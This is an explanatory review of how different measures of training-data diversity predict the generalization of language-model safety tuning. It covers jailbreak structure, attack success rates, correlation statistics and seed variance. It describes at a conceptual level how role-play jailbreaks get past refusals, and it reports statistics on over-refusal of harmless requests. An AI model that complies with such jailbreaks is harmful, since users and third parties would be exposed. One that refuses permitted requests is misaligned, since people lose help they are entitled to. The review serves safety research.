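# Which kind of training-data diversity predicts how well language model safety generalizes: the evidence from embeddings, activations, gradients and taxonomies

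## What does it mean for safety training data to be diverse?

Training-data diversity is the degree to which the examples in a training set differ from one another. It matters especially in safety tuning, which teaches a language model to handle harmful requests by training it on examples where the answer refuses, warns or redirects. Earlier stages of training do little to teach a model when to refuse, and developers can't collect an example of every harmful request, so the model has to generalize from the safety examples to requests they don't cover. The usual advice to make these examples diverse is incomplete because it doesn't specify how they should differ. Prompts can differ in wording, in subject, in the trick they use to get past a refusal, or in the effect that training on them has on the model, and a set that varies a lot in one of these respects may vary little in another.

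In an early experiment that later work still builds on, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*) trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Paid workers had written the harmful prompts for the AI company Anthropic while trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe answers. Without safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 added examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially with no visible loss of general ability.

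A side experiment in that work varied the grammatical form of the training prompts while keeping their subject matter the same. The workers had mostly written questions ("How do I break into a house?"), which Bianchi and colleagues had turned into instructions to write a guide to the same thing. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions or on an even mixture of the two.

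### Why safety sets stay small

One reason is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 to $1.55, by dividing the reported cost of that same Anthropic collection (at least $60,000) by its number of examples. The figure covers only crowdworkers' labour. Experts cost more per item and work more slowly, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still treats expert annotation as non-negotiable for safety-critical evaluation, such as detecting harmful outputs. Examples that language models write and label are far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues paid between one and two cents for each of theirs, though these were for helpfulness and summarization, not safety.

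Cheap synthetic text has made some very large safety datasets possible. WildJailbreak, which reworks attack strategies from real user logs, has 262,000 examples. Larger datasets also take more compute to train on. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed 289.2 GPU-hours to train on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.99 for their own set of 2,400 examples.

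The other reason is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. Bianchi and colleagues tested for it with 50 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was exaggeratedly cautious on more than half of them. How many safety examples a model can be trained on before it over-refuses depends heavily on how the answers are written. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) varied both the number of safety examples, from 256 to 2,048, and the style of the answers. With bare refusals as answers, the share of harmless look-alikes that Llama-3.1-8B answered properly fell from 48 to 16 percent as the set grew. With answers that explained the danger but left out the stock refusal phrase, the share went from 71 to 70 percent. A comparison between two selections of prompts is therefore fair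 only if the style of answer stays fixed.

Many researchers still work with a few hundred safety examples, so each wasted example matters. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), for instance, mixed 200 harmful queries into 2,000 training pairs and picked the 200 by hand to cover the categories of inappropriate content.

### What the model should generalize to

Generalization here means safe behaviour on kinds of prompt that were absent from training. The simplest test uses what researchers call a held-out harm, a type of harm left out of training. For example, a model trained on fraud and weapons might be tested on stalking. A held-out attack is a method of persuasion left out of training. Most such attacks are jailbreaks, prompts written to make a safety-tuned model comply with a harmful request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) divides a typical jailbreak into a template, which supplies a setting that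 seems to justify the harmful behaviour, and a payload, the harmful request itself. Since the payload is usually replaceable, a test can pair a familiar template with a new payload or a new template with a familiar payload, and good results on one kind of test do not guarantee good results on the other. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces some jailbreaks to mismatched generalization, its term for safety training that covers a narrower range than pretraining did.

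The standard measure is the unsafe rate, the share of harmful test prompts that receive an unsafe answer. When the prompts are attacks, it is called the attack success rate. A model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero, so a third test, on harmless requests, is needed to measure the over-refusal rate. Li and colleagues combine the two sides in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of one minus the average over-refusal rate and one minus the average unsafe rate. A single score is convenient for ranking datasets, but it can rise because a model gives fewer unsafe answers or because it refuses fewer harmless requests, and only the first change is relevant to robustness to new harms.

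### Four spaces in which to compare examples

Comparing two examples requires placing them in a representation space, meaning a set of coordinates or labels. Research on safety data uses four kinds of representation space.

A text embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a separate model, called a sentence encoder, computes from a text. The encoder is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and common encoder, turns any sentence into 384 numbers. The embedding depends only on the text and the encoder, so a prompt has the same embedding even if two language models react to it in opposite ways.

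As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes an activation vector, called the hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Getting one vector per prompt therefore requires choosing a layer and a token, or averaging over several. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) used layer 15 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and the last token of the prompt. Earlier work had found safety-relevant information in the middle layers, and the model starts its answer from the last token, where the decision to comply or refuse largely takes shape. For mathematical reasoning, which develops over a long text, they averaged over all tokens. The choice of position matters. *HARC* (2026) measures separate directions in activation space for harmfulness and refusal, on both the prompt and the response. In the response, two jailbreak methods cluster with plainly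 harmful requests, while a third, which uses code, falls in a separate region.

A gradient representation describes what training on an example would do to the model. The loss on an example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$ is $-\log P(y \mid x;\theta)$, which is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ finds the answer improbable. Its gradient has one component per parameter, and each component is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter moves. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, scale this gradient to length one:

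$$g(x,y)=\frac{-\nabla_\theta \log P(y\mid x;\theta)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \log P(y\mid x;\theta)\rVert}$$

They compute the gradients with a small off-the-shelf model rather than the one they intend to train. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of parameters, so they multiply each gradient by a random matrix of plus and minus ones, which shrinks it to 1,024 numbers while approximately preserving the dot products between examples. The gradient depends on the answer as well as the prompt, so a harmful request paired with a curt refusal gives a different gradient from the same request paired with an explanation, whereas an embedding of the prompt is the same in both cases.

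A taxonomy is a human-made list of categories. BeaverTails, which *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses as a source of safety data, has about 330,000 prompt-response pairs that people have annotated using 14 safety categories. Other taxonomies sort prompts by jailbreak tactic. Category labels are easy to read and audit, but a plain list of them doesn't show how similar the categories are, so fraud counts as no closer to identity theft than to bomb-making.

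Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not fit this fourfold division exactly, because their features come from the model, as activations do, but people can read many of them as they would read a taxonomy. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. *IRDS* (2026) describes the features as directions in an overcomplete dictionary, many of which match recognizable concepts. Li and colleagues used an SAE with 32 times as many features as the model layer has dimensions, and counted a feature as present in a prompt if it was active at any token. The features included one for biological weapons, one for pornographic vocabulary and one for punctuation. Kang and colleagues instead shorten the activation vector with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which activations vary most. In their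 safety experiment, 25 directions retained 73 percent of the variance.

SAE features may be less reliable than their readability suggests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and got substantially different features, although the spaces those features spanned were similar. The number of features counted in a dataset therefore depends partly on which SAE is used.

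### One set of prompts, two groupings

Four hypothetical prompts illustrate the difference between spaces. Two are about breaking into a house and two are about forging an email from a bank. In each pair, one prompt asks for the method directly and the other asks the model to play a criminal in a story who explains it.

| | Asked plainly | Asked through role-play |
|---|---|---|
| **House break-in** | A | B |
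| **Forged bank email** | C | D |

Consider four harmful requests: a plain request for help with a break-in, a role-played version of it, a plain request for a forgery, and a role-played version of that. If a dataset has room for only two of them, the two break-in requests look redundant under a taxonomy of topics but fully varied under a taxonomy of tactics. The two plain requests look varied by topic but redundant by tactic. The plain break-in request and the role-played forgery request together cover every category in both taxonomies, yet a model trained on them has seen neither a role-played break-in nor a plain request for a forgery. Under a finer taxonomy, with one category for each combination of topic and tactic, that pair covers only two of the four categories.

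With vectors, nobody decides in advance which grouping is right. An encoder may put A beside B because both are about burglary, or B beside D because most of each text is a long theatrical preamble. The result depends a good deal on how the encoder was trained. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found that diversity measures don't detect variety in topic when the embeddings come from an encoder built to detect writing style.

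Activations can group prompts in yet another way. Kang and colleagues gathered 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers, each with its own attack, and found that many prompts with very different texts lay close together in the model's layer-15 activations. If so, a training set that spans many named attacks could still consist largely of prompts that produce similar activations. However, their evidence is a two-dimensional projection, and points that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in the others.

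### From a space to a diversity score

A diversity score reduces a whole dataset to one number. The most common one for embeddings is mean pairwise distance, which is the average distance between every two examples. The distance is often one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For example, if two of three vectors are identical and the third is at right angles to both, the cosine distances are 0, 1 and 1, so the mean is 2/3. If all three are at right angles to one another, the mean is 1.

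The average distance between prompts rises little once a set is already varied. Suppose 100 prompts fall into ten groups of ten, with identical vectors within each group and vectors at right angles between groups. The mean cosine distance between pairs of prompts is about 0.91. If the 100 prompts instead fell into twenty groups of five, the set would have twice as many kinds of prompt, but the mean would rise only to about 0.96.

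Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that avoids this. They borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species, the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. A dataset has no ready-made species, so Friedman and Dieng start from similarities. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all $n$ examples, with each example's similarity to itself equal to 1, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. For a suitable similarity function (technically, a positive semidefinite one) these eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one. They can therefore play the part of the species' shares, each one giving the weight of an independent direction in the data. The Vendi score is

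$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $0\log 0$ counts as 0. For the three vectors of which two are identical, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is about 1.89: a little under two distinct examples, because the weight is uneven. Three vectors at right angles give 1/3 three times over and a score of exactly 3. In the case of the 100 prompts, the score doubles from 10 to 20 when the number of groups does.

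Prompts A to D also show that the Vendi score can rise with the number of independent dimensions along which prompts vary, even when the mean distance stays the same. If two prompts count as fully similar whenever they share a topic, regardless of tactic, the four prompts have a Vendi score of 2 and a mean distance of 2/3. Counting by tactic alone gives the same two values. If a shared topic and a shared tactic each contribute half a unit of similarity, the mean distance is still 2/3, but the Vendi score rises to about 2.83 because the similarity measure now includes both dimensions. Friedman and Dieng make the same point with coloured shapes.

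Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They controlled each set's variety through the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were. They then correlated each measure's ranking of the sets with the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match. The Vendi score averaged 0.77, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data but fell to about half that level on real sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its failures varied with the encoder, which suggests that the embeddings are partly responsible. The test shows how well a score detects variety that is known to be present, but not whether that variety makes a better training set.

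Coverage, a simpler score, is the share of regions, features or categories with at least one chosen example. It suits taxonomy categories and SAE features because each is either present in an example or absent. Dense vectors have no natural units to count, so people usually divide the space into clusters and count those. *Less is Enough* (2026) points out that when a cluster contains several features, one example from it makes them all count as covered, even those the example lacks. This argument treats SAE features as the true units, which is debatable because SAEs are unstable, but the two counts do differ.

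Diversity scores from different spaces can't be compared as raw numbers, but we can compare how they rank datasets, and these rankings can disagree. Jung and colleagues built two collections of mathematics problems, one with varied reasoning patterns but narrow topics and phrasing, and the other with varied topics and phrasing but narrow reasoning patterns. They used the same formula, the Vendi score, to measure the diversity of gradients and text embeddings in samples of 10,000. The gradient score was higher for the collection with varied reasoning (63.2 against 51.9), while the text embedding score was higher for the one with varied topics and phrasing (24.5 against 22.0).

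### Choosing a varied subset

Measuring diversity and selecting for it are separate tasks, and researchers mostly select with one of two simple rules. The first is k-means sampling, which divides the pool of examples into $k$ clusters. The algorithm assigns each example to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until little changes. The researcher then draws examples from every cluster, so that a crowded region cannot fill the whole sample.

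Farthest-point sampling uses no clusters. It begins with one example and keeps adding whichever remaining example lies farthest from everything already chosen. If $S_t$ is the set after $t$ choices and $z_i$ is the vector of example $i$, the next choice is

$$i_{t+1}=\arg\max_{i\notin S_t}\ \min_{j\in S_t}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$$

This rule quickly approximates a solution to the harder problem of choosing a set so that no example in the pool is far from the nearest chosen one. Kang and colleagues applied it to their compressed activations.

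If five prompts lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, farthest-point sampling that starts from 0 picks 10 next and then 2. Sampling by k-means with two clusters separates the prompts at 0, 1 and 2 from those at 9 and 10, then draws one at random from each cluster. If the prompt at 10 is garbled text, farthest-point sampling still picks it right after 0, whereas k-means sampling picks it half the time. Odd prompts lie far from everything else, so selecting for distance will pick them unless someone has cleaned the pool first.

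### Diversity and relevance

A training set can also improve because its examples are relevant, that is, close to whatever the model will face in the test. Relevance belongs to a single example in relation to a target, while diversity belongs to a set. The mathematics of gradients shows how near the two ideas are to each other. If training on an example $z$ changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the loss $\ell$ on a test example $z'$ falls by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients:

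$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

Someone who knows the target can rank the pool by this product and take the top examples. Jung and colleagues consider the case where the target is unknown. They treat all test examples as equally likely and spread the training gradients out so that some will point in a useful direction. This approach seems natural for safety, where the next jailbreak is by definition unknown, but it is not guaranteed to work, because the attacks people actually write need not be evenly spread.

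Ranking examples one at a time is known to select redundant ones. If the target is role-play attacks, prompt B and a near copy of B will both rank at the top, even though the second adds almost nothing. *IRDS* avoids this by scoring the set as a whole, so content that two examples share counts only once.

Many methods select for both relevance and diversity. Li and colleagues first select for relevance by keeping only the SAE features that are active more often on safety data than on general instructions. They then select for diversity by adding, step by step, the prompts that contribute the most new safety features for their length. If the resulting set beats a random one, either step could explain the improvement. Separating their effects would take at least one more training set, chosen using the same safety features but without favoring prompts that add new ones.

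## How can an experiment show that diversity predicts robustness?

Researchers have two ways to test whether a diversity score is related to how safely a model behaves. In a correlation study, they build many training sets of the same size, train a model on each, and check whether the sets with higher diversity scores give better test results. In a selection contest, they use a diversity rule to choose one set, draw others of the same size at random from the same pool, and compare the resulting models. A contest takes far fewer training runs and shows developers whether the rule is worth using, but only a correlation study can show whether the score separates better sets from worse ones in general.

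### What a contest leaves open

Comparing a typical random set of prompts with one chosen to maximize a diversity score tests only two levels of diversity. If the second set gives better results, the benefit may grow steadily with diversity or appear only near the top of the range. The selection rule may also have picked prompts that help for reasons unrelated to diversity.

Li and colleagues used several rules to choose sets of 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core, a synthetic safety dataset, including one rule that produced a deliberately narrow set. They trained the same model on each set. The set that covered the most safety features for its length had a lower unsafe rate than the random set on all six tests. If coverage predicted results throughout its range, the set that covered as few features as possible should have done worse than the random one. It did worse on three tests and better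 on the other three. Li and colleagues count these results as support for coverage, but the results are at least as consistent with coverage mattering only near the top of its range.

A score can also correlate well with results overall and still wrongly predict which of two selection methods works better. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 sets of 10,000 general instructions and trained LLaMA-3-8B on each. Across these sets, the Vendi score correlated at 0.85 with performance on two chat benchmarks. But the sets chosen by one selection rule, Repr Filter, had higher Vendi scores than random sets and led to worse performance.

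### Spearman correlation

The figure of 0.85 is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the most diverse set gives the best result, the second most diverse gives the second best, and so on, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of set $i$, and no ranks tie, the correlation over $n$ sets is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

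Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so one extreme dataset can dominate it. Spearman correlation uses only how the datasets rank on each variable.

As a small worked example, consider the average results for five of the selection rules that Yang and colleagues tried, all of which drew on the same pool. Repr Filter accepts an example only if it is far enough from those already chosen, and QDIT adds whichever example makes the set most representative of the pool. The Vendi scores are on Yang and colleagues' scale, and the result is a sum of standardized benchmark scores.

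| Selection rule | Vendi score | Diversity rank | Result | Result rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest-point | 2.53 | 1 | 1.31 | 2 | 1 |
| Repr Filter | 2.23 | 2 | 1.05 | 5 | 9 |
| k-means | 1.70 | 3 | 1.32 | 1 | 4 |
| Random | 1.61 | 4 | 1.20 | 4 | 0 |
| QDIT | 1.59 | 5 | 1.25 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is $1-(6\times18)/(5\times24)=0.1$. This is far below 0.85 because the full collection also includes random samples from single sources, some of them much weaker, and sets padded with duplicates, which have very low diversity and very poor results. Adding the averages for those groups to the five in the table raises the correlation to 0.78. The Vendi score therefore separates bad sets from good ones here, but it gives little help in choosing among the good ones, which is mostly what a developer with a clean pool has to do.

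But five datasets are too few to establish much. They can be ranked in only 120 orders, and five of those give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so chance would produce such a figure about once in 24 attempts. Eight or ten datasets are not much better. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9 with ten datasets, and from −0.2 to 0.9 with eight. *Less is Enough* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between coverage of relevant SAE features and skill at detecting toxic text. If that figure comes from the eight synthetic datasets the paper compares, its interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

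With 53 datasets, the interval around 0.85 shrinks to roughly 0.75 to 0.91 if the datasets are independent. Those of Yang and colleagues are not fully independent. They ran each selection rule at least three times on the same source, and the repeats probably resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is greater. Drawing more subsets at random would not solve the problem, because large random samples from one pool all have nearly the same diversity. Researchers have to vary diversity deliberately, and their method may change other properties of the data too.

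### What else can differ between training sets

Length is one such property. A long prompt can contain more of the features that a coverage score counts, so a rule that maximizes coverage tends to pick long prompts, many of which are jailbreaks. Without its correction for length, Li and colleagues' rule lowered the unsafe rate on one benchmark's jailbreaks to 11.8 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for random selection. But it raised the unsafe rate on the same benchmark's plain harmful requests to 4.4 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for random selection.

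Long answers can also help by themselves. *H-MSAE* (2026), which selects general instruction data, reports that choosing the longest responses is a strong baseline. It adds that when a training program packs several examples into each sequence, the number of training steps depends on their length. An experiment can control for this by giving every set the same distribution of lengths, as *H-MSAE* does with quotas taken from the pool, and training for the same number of steps. Shortening the texts only when computing the diversity score does not remove the effect of length on training. Yang and colleagues computed embeddings from at most 256 tokens per example, which limits the effect of length on the score, but they trained on much longer texts.

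Even if two training sets are the same length, one may contain more jailbreaks, and a model trained on it may resist jailbreaks better for that reason alone. To remove this difference, an experimenter can use the same number of plain requests and the same number of jailbreaks in every set, and apply the diversity rule separately within each group. To study jailbreak tactics, the experimenter should vary the mix of tactics while keeping the total number of jailbreaks the same.

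Answer quality is harder to hold constant because prompts from different sources usually come with answers by different writers. Yang and colleagues removed anomalous examples and avoided selection rules that filter for quality, but some of their sets still came from separate sources. One was Dolly, which a company's employees wrote, so a poor result for Dolly could be due to its answers as much as its diversity. Jung and colleagues, whose correlation study covers more than 300 training runs, had a single model write all the problems and solutions. In safety tuning, one model can answer every selected prompt under the same instructions. This also keeps the style of the answers consistent, though a model may still answer some prompts better than others.

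An experiment should give every set the same number of examples, because a larger set usually covers more categories and also gives the model more training. *Less is Enough* kept the total at 200 examples while raising the share of missing features they covered from 30 to 100 percent. Detection of toxic text improved, so the gain did not depend on adding examples.

A diverse training set may also do well because it is more relevant to the test. *HARC* finds no exact matches between its training prompts and the attack prompts in its tests, but one of its comparison training sets covers the same topics as the tests. Removing exact copies and near-copies is therefore only a first step. Testing on held-out harms, attacks or whole sources is a stronger control. Experimenters can also measure how far each test prompt is from its nearest training prompt, then check whether diversity is still associated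 with better results among training sets that are equally close to the test.

Finally, measuring over-refusal can change which training set looks better. Li and colleagues compared their complete dataset of 2,400 examples, half of them harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with a random sample of the same size from the dataset that supplied their harmful prompts. The LLaMA model trained on the random sample had a lower average unsafe rate (2.3 percent versus 4.4 percent) but refused more of the harmless test requests (52 percent versus 28 percent).

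Reporting both rates exposes this trade-off, but a fair comparison also requires the same share of harmless look-alikes in every set. Another of their experiments comes close to that by training the same model on 2,400 selected safety prompts with no look-alikes. The model had an average unsafe rate of 2.1 percent and refused 56 percent of harmless requests, both close to the figures for the random sample. The full dataset's large advantage in F1 score on this model therefore can't come from the choice of safety prompts alone.

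### Noise from test prompts and training runs

After controlling for all of these differences, an experimenter still has to rule out chance. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 percent of 500 test prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of the requests of interest, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{500}}\approx0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval runs from about 16.5 to 23.5 percent. The difference between two such models, each tested on its own 500 prompts, has a standard error of 2.5 points. Testing both models on the same prompts helps, because prompts that both handle in the same way cancel out. If 30 prompts defeat only the first model and 20 defeat only the second, the difference is 2 points and its standard error is 1.4.

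These calculations treat the two models as fixed, but training the same model on the same data again gives a somewhat different one, because chance elements such as the order of the examples change with a number called the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73 percent of the requests under one seed and 82 percent under another. Random sampling of the answers accounts for part of that gap. The spread may also be different in safety tuning, because the training in this experiment weakened the models' safety.

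### Identically trained models with different weaknesses

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this variation in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 base models of one billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 mixtures of text, using three seeds per mixture. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training and other fine-tuning, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a guard model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its answers to that prompt that were not refusals.

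Chang and colleagues then compared the models prompt by prompt, using Pearson correlations corrected for the noise in 20 samples. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses, with an average correlation of 0.984. For models from different pretraining runs, the correlation was 0.811 when the runs used the same text mixture and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the mixtures differed. Fixing the pretraining seed made little difference. When they repeated one run from its original seed, models from the repeats and the original had a correlation of only 0.844, because small hardware effects are enough to change the course of training.

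Average vulnerability also varied, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between text mixtures, 2.7 points between pretraining runs on the same mixture, and 2.1 points between repeats of the fine-tuning. Sampling the answers added only 0.15 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two text mixtures using one model from each, the order differed from that of the six-model averages 23 percent of the time.

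The choice of attack is another source of error. In the test of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a given model was still the best in 67 percent of cases after fine-tuning was repeated, but in only 27 percent after a new pretraining run. A safety dataset that protects one model against its most effective attack may therefore be less useful for a model from another run.

In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets, and kept everything else fixed. When models shared a pretraining run but had different safety data, their patterns of weaknesses had a correlation of only 0.558, compared with 0.81 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Changing the safety data therefore altered the pattern more than changing the run did. Average vulnerability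 also fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.25, although Chang and colleagues had predicted a rise.

Nearly all of the drop in correlation came from test prompts taken from WildJailbreak. The correlation was 0.39 on those prompts and 0.82 on human-written jailbreaks from another benchmark, HarmBench. The original safety data included WildJailbreak's training prompts, and the replacement did not. This difference seems likely to explain the result. If it does, filtering out near-copies does not remove the influence of a shared source, because Chang and colleagues had already dropped test prompts that shared an eight-word sequence with the original training data. The experiment does not isolate diversity, because the two safety datasets also differ in how often their answers refuse, and only the original contains refusals of harmless requests. The result also rests mainly on three base models and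 one replacement dataset.

### What a single training run can support

Most comparisons of safety datasets start from one base model, so variation between pretraining runs affects both sides equally and does not directly add noise. It does limit how far the result applies to other base models. Variation between repeats of the fine-tuning, however, adds noise to every comparison. If its standard deviation is 2.1 points, as in the models of Chang and colleagues, the difference between two datasets with one run each has a standard error of about 3 points. A diverse set would then need a lead of about 6 points to be distinguishable from this noise, even if the test added no error of its own. With three runs per dataset, a lead of about 3.4 points would be enough. The noise is probably smaller for models whose unsafe rate is already close to zero, but so is the room for improvement. The diverse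 set also needs to be compared with several random sets, because some random sets are better than others.

A single training run can be enough to detect a large effect. *DACE* (2026), which trains a model against a varied and evolving set of attacks, repeated its training with three seeds on one model. Its main safety gains over an earlier method were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds, while some smaller differences in general helpfulness were within the noise. Its results on two other models come from single runs. *HARC* also used three seeds for its own method but only one for most of the comparison methods, so it doesn't measure how much their results vary between seeds, which also affects the comparison.

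Correlation studies can tolerate single runs better, because errors in individual results partly average out over many datasets. But noise still pulls the correlation toward zero. If $R$ is the share of the variation in test results that comes from real differences between datasets rather than from chance, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

When real differences and noise are equally large, $R$ is one half, and even a diversity score that predicted the real differences perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.71. Adding datasets would narrow the interval around that figure but wouldn't raise it. To raise it, an experiment needs repeated training runs on each dataset or, if most of the noise comes from the test itself, more test prompts.

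## Which space's diversity scores track results in general instruction tuning?

The largest experiments on diversity scores come from outside safety, mainly from mathematics and general chat, where automatic scoring makes it practical to train hundreds of models. In most of these experiments, more diverse training sets produce better models. Their results differ on which score best predicts model quality, partly because some compare spaces and others compare formulas within one space.

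### G-Vendi, a diversity score for gradients

Jung and colleagues made the most direct comparison of spaces. Their own score, G-Vendi, is the Vendi score of a dataset's normalized gradients after random projection to 1,024 numbers. The gradients come from a small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Jung and colleagues use the proxy as released, whereas earlier gradient methods often needed a round of training on similar data first. If the projected gradients form the rows of a matrix $G$ for a set of $n$ examples, the score uses the eigenvalues of

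$$K=\frac{GG^{T}}{n}.$$

For 100,000 examples, $K$ would have ten billion entries. But $G^TG/n$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues and is only 1,024 by 1,024, so the score takes little compute once the gradients are available. *Spokes* (2026) has since applied the score to selecting pretraining data.

Jung and colleagues tested the score on mathematics and on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each task, a single large model wrote a pool of 1.5 million examples, which kept quality roughly constant. The researchers drew 300 subsets from the two pools. The mathematics subsets had 100,000, 50,000 or 10,000 examples each, and the language inference subsets had 50,000 or 10,000.

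The researchers built subsets that covered a wide range of diversity. They drew some at random and others evenly from k-means clusters. To make low-diversity subsets, they started with a few examples and repeatedly added similar ones. They also mixed subsets of different kinds. They used both gradients and text embeddings to guide this process, so that both diversity scores would vary widely.

They then trained a model on each subset (Llama-3.2-1B for mathematics, DeBERTa-v3-large for language inference) and tested it on seven benchmarks for its task that had not been used to make the data. Because some benchmarks are much harder than others, they divided each accuracy by that of a model trained on the whole pool before averaging. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each diversity score and the results. Its last column uses test questions from the two datasets that had seeded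 the mathematics pool.

| Score | Mathematics, unseen benchmarks | Language inference, unseen benchmarks | Mathematics, familiar test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi (gradients) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of labelled skills | 0.81 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Vendi score (text embeddings) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Mean pairwise distance (text embeddings) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
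| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 | −0.34 |

Jung and colleagues label all these figures as results for sets of 100,000 examples, but their largest language-inference sets had 50,000, so the middle column must refer to smaller sets. GPT-4 extracted a taxonomy of skills from the seed problems, and a second model used it to label each new problem. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. Its correlation with results changes sign between the tasks, so it is not a reliable general predictor.

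Gradient diversity correlates with results much more strongly than the Vendi score on embeddings does for mathematics, but only slightly more strongly for language inference. If the 300 subsets were divided evenly among the five combinations of task and size, each correlation rests on about 60 sets. The 95 percent intervals for mathematics would then be about 0.84 to 0.94 for gradients and 0.62 to 0.85 for the Vendi score. For language inference they would overlap heavily, at 0.83 to 0.94 and 0.75 to 0.90. Because both scores describe the same sets, the difference between their correlations can be estimated more precisely than these separate intervals suggest, but the difference of 0.05 on language inference is still small.

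Every score in the table predicted mathematics results better on unseen benchmarks than on familiar test sets. A diverse training set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse one of 100,000 on the unseen benchmarks, while size mattered more on the familiar tests. Very low diversity still hurt results on the familiar tests, but above a G-Vendi score of about 40, more diversity did not reliably improve results for training sets of 100,000.

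The gradient score also depends on the proxy model. On the mathematics sets of 10,000, its correlation with results was 0.90 with the original proxy and 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It fell to 0.77 with the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has had no instruction tuning, only slightly above the 0.75 for text embeddings on the larger sets. The advantage of gradients may therefore require an instruction-tuned proxy.

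Jung and colleagues warn that the correlation appears only when data quality is carefully controlled, and that G-Vendi alone cannot rank two datasets made in different ways. They also tested other student models, but on only five subsets of 10,000 examples each. More diverse subsets gave better results for all three students, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by up to 25.4 percent between subsets.

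### What makes two gradients similar

Jung and colleagues made the two collections of mathematics problems that gradients and embeddings ranked in opposite orders. They gave a language model some seed problems as examples and a persona, a short description of a person to write as. DiverseReason used 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, while DiversePersona used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. Each collection had 100,000 problems, and the researchers trained models on samples from each.

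| Sample | Result on unseen benchmarks | G-Vendi | Vendi score on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason, 10,000 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona, 10,000 | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| DiverseReason, 50,000 | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| DiversePersona, 50,000 | 42.1 | 87.9 | 31.2 |

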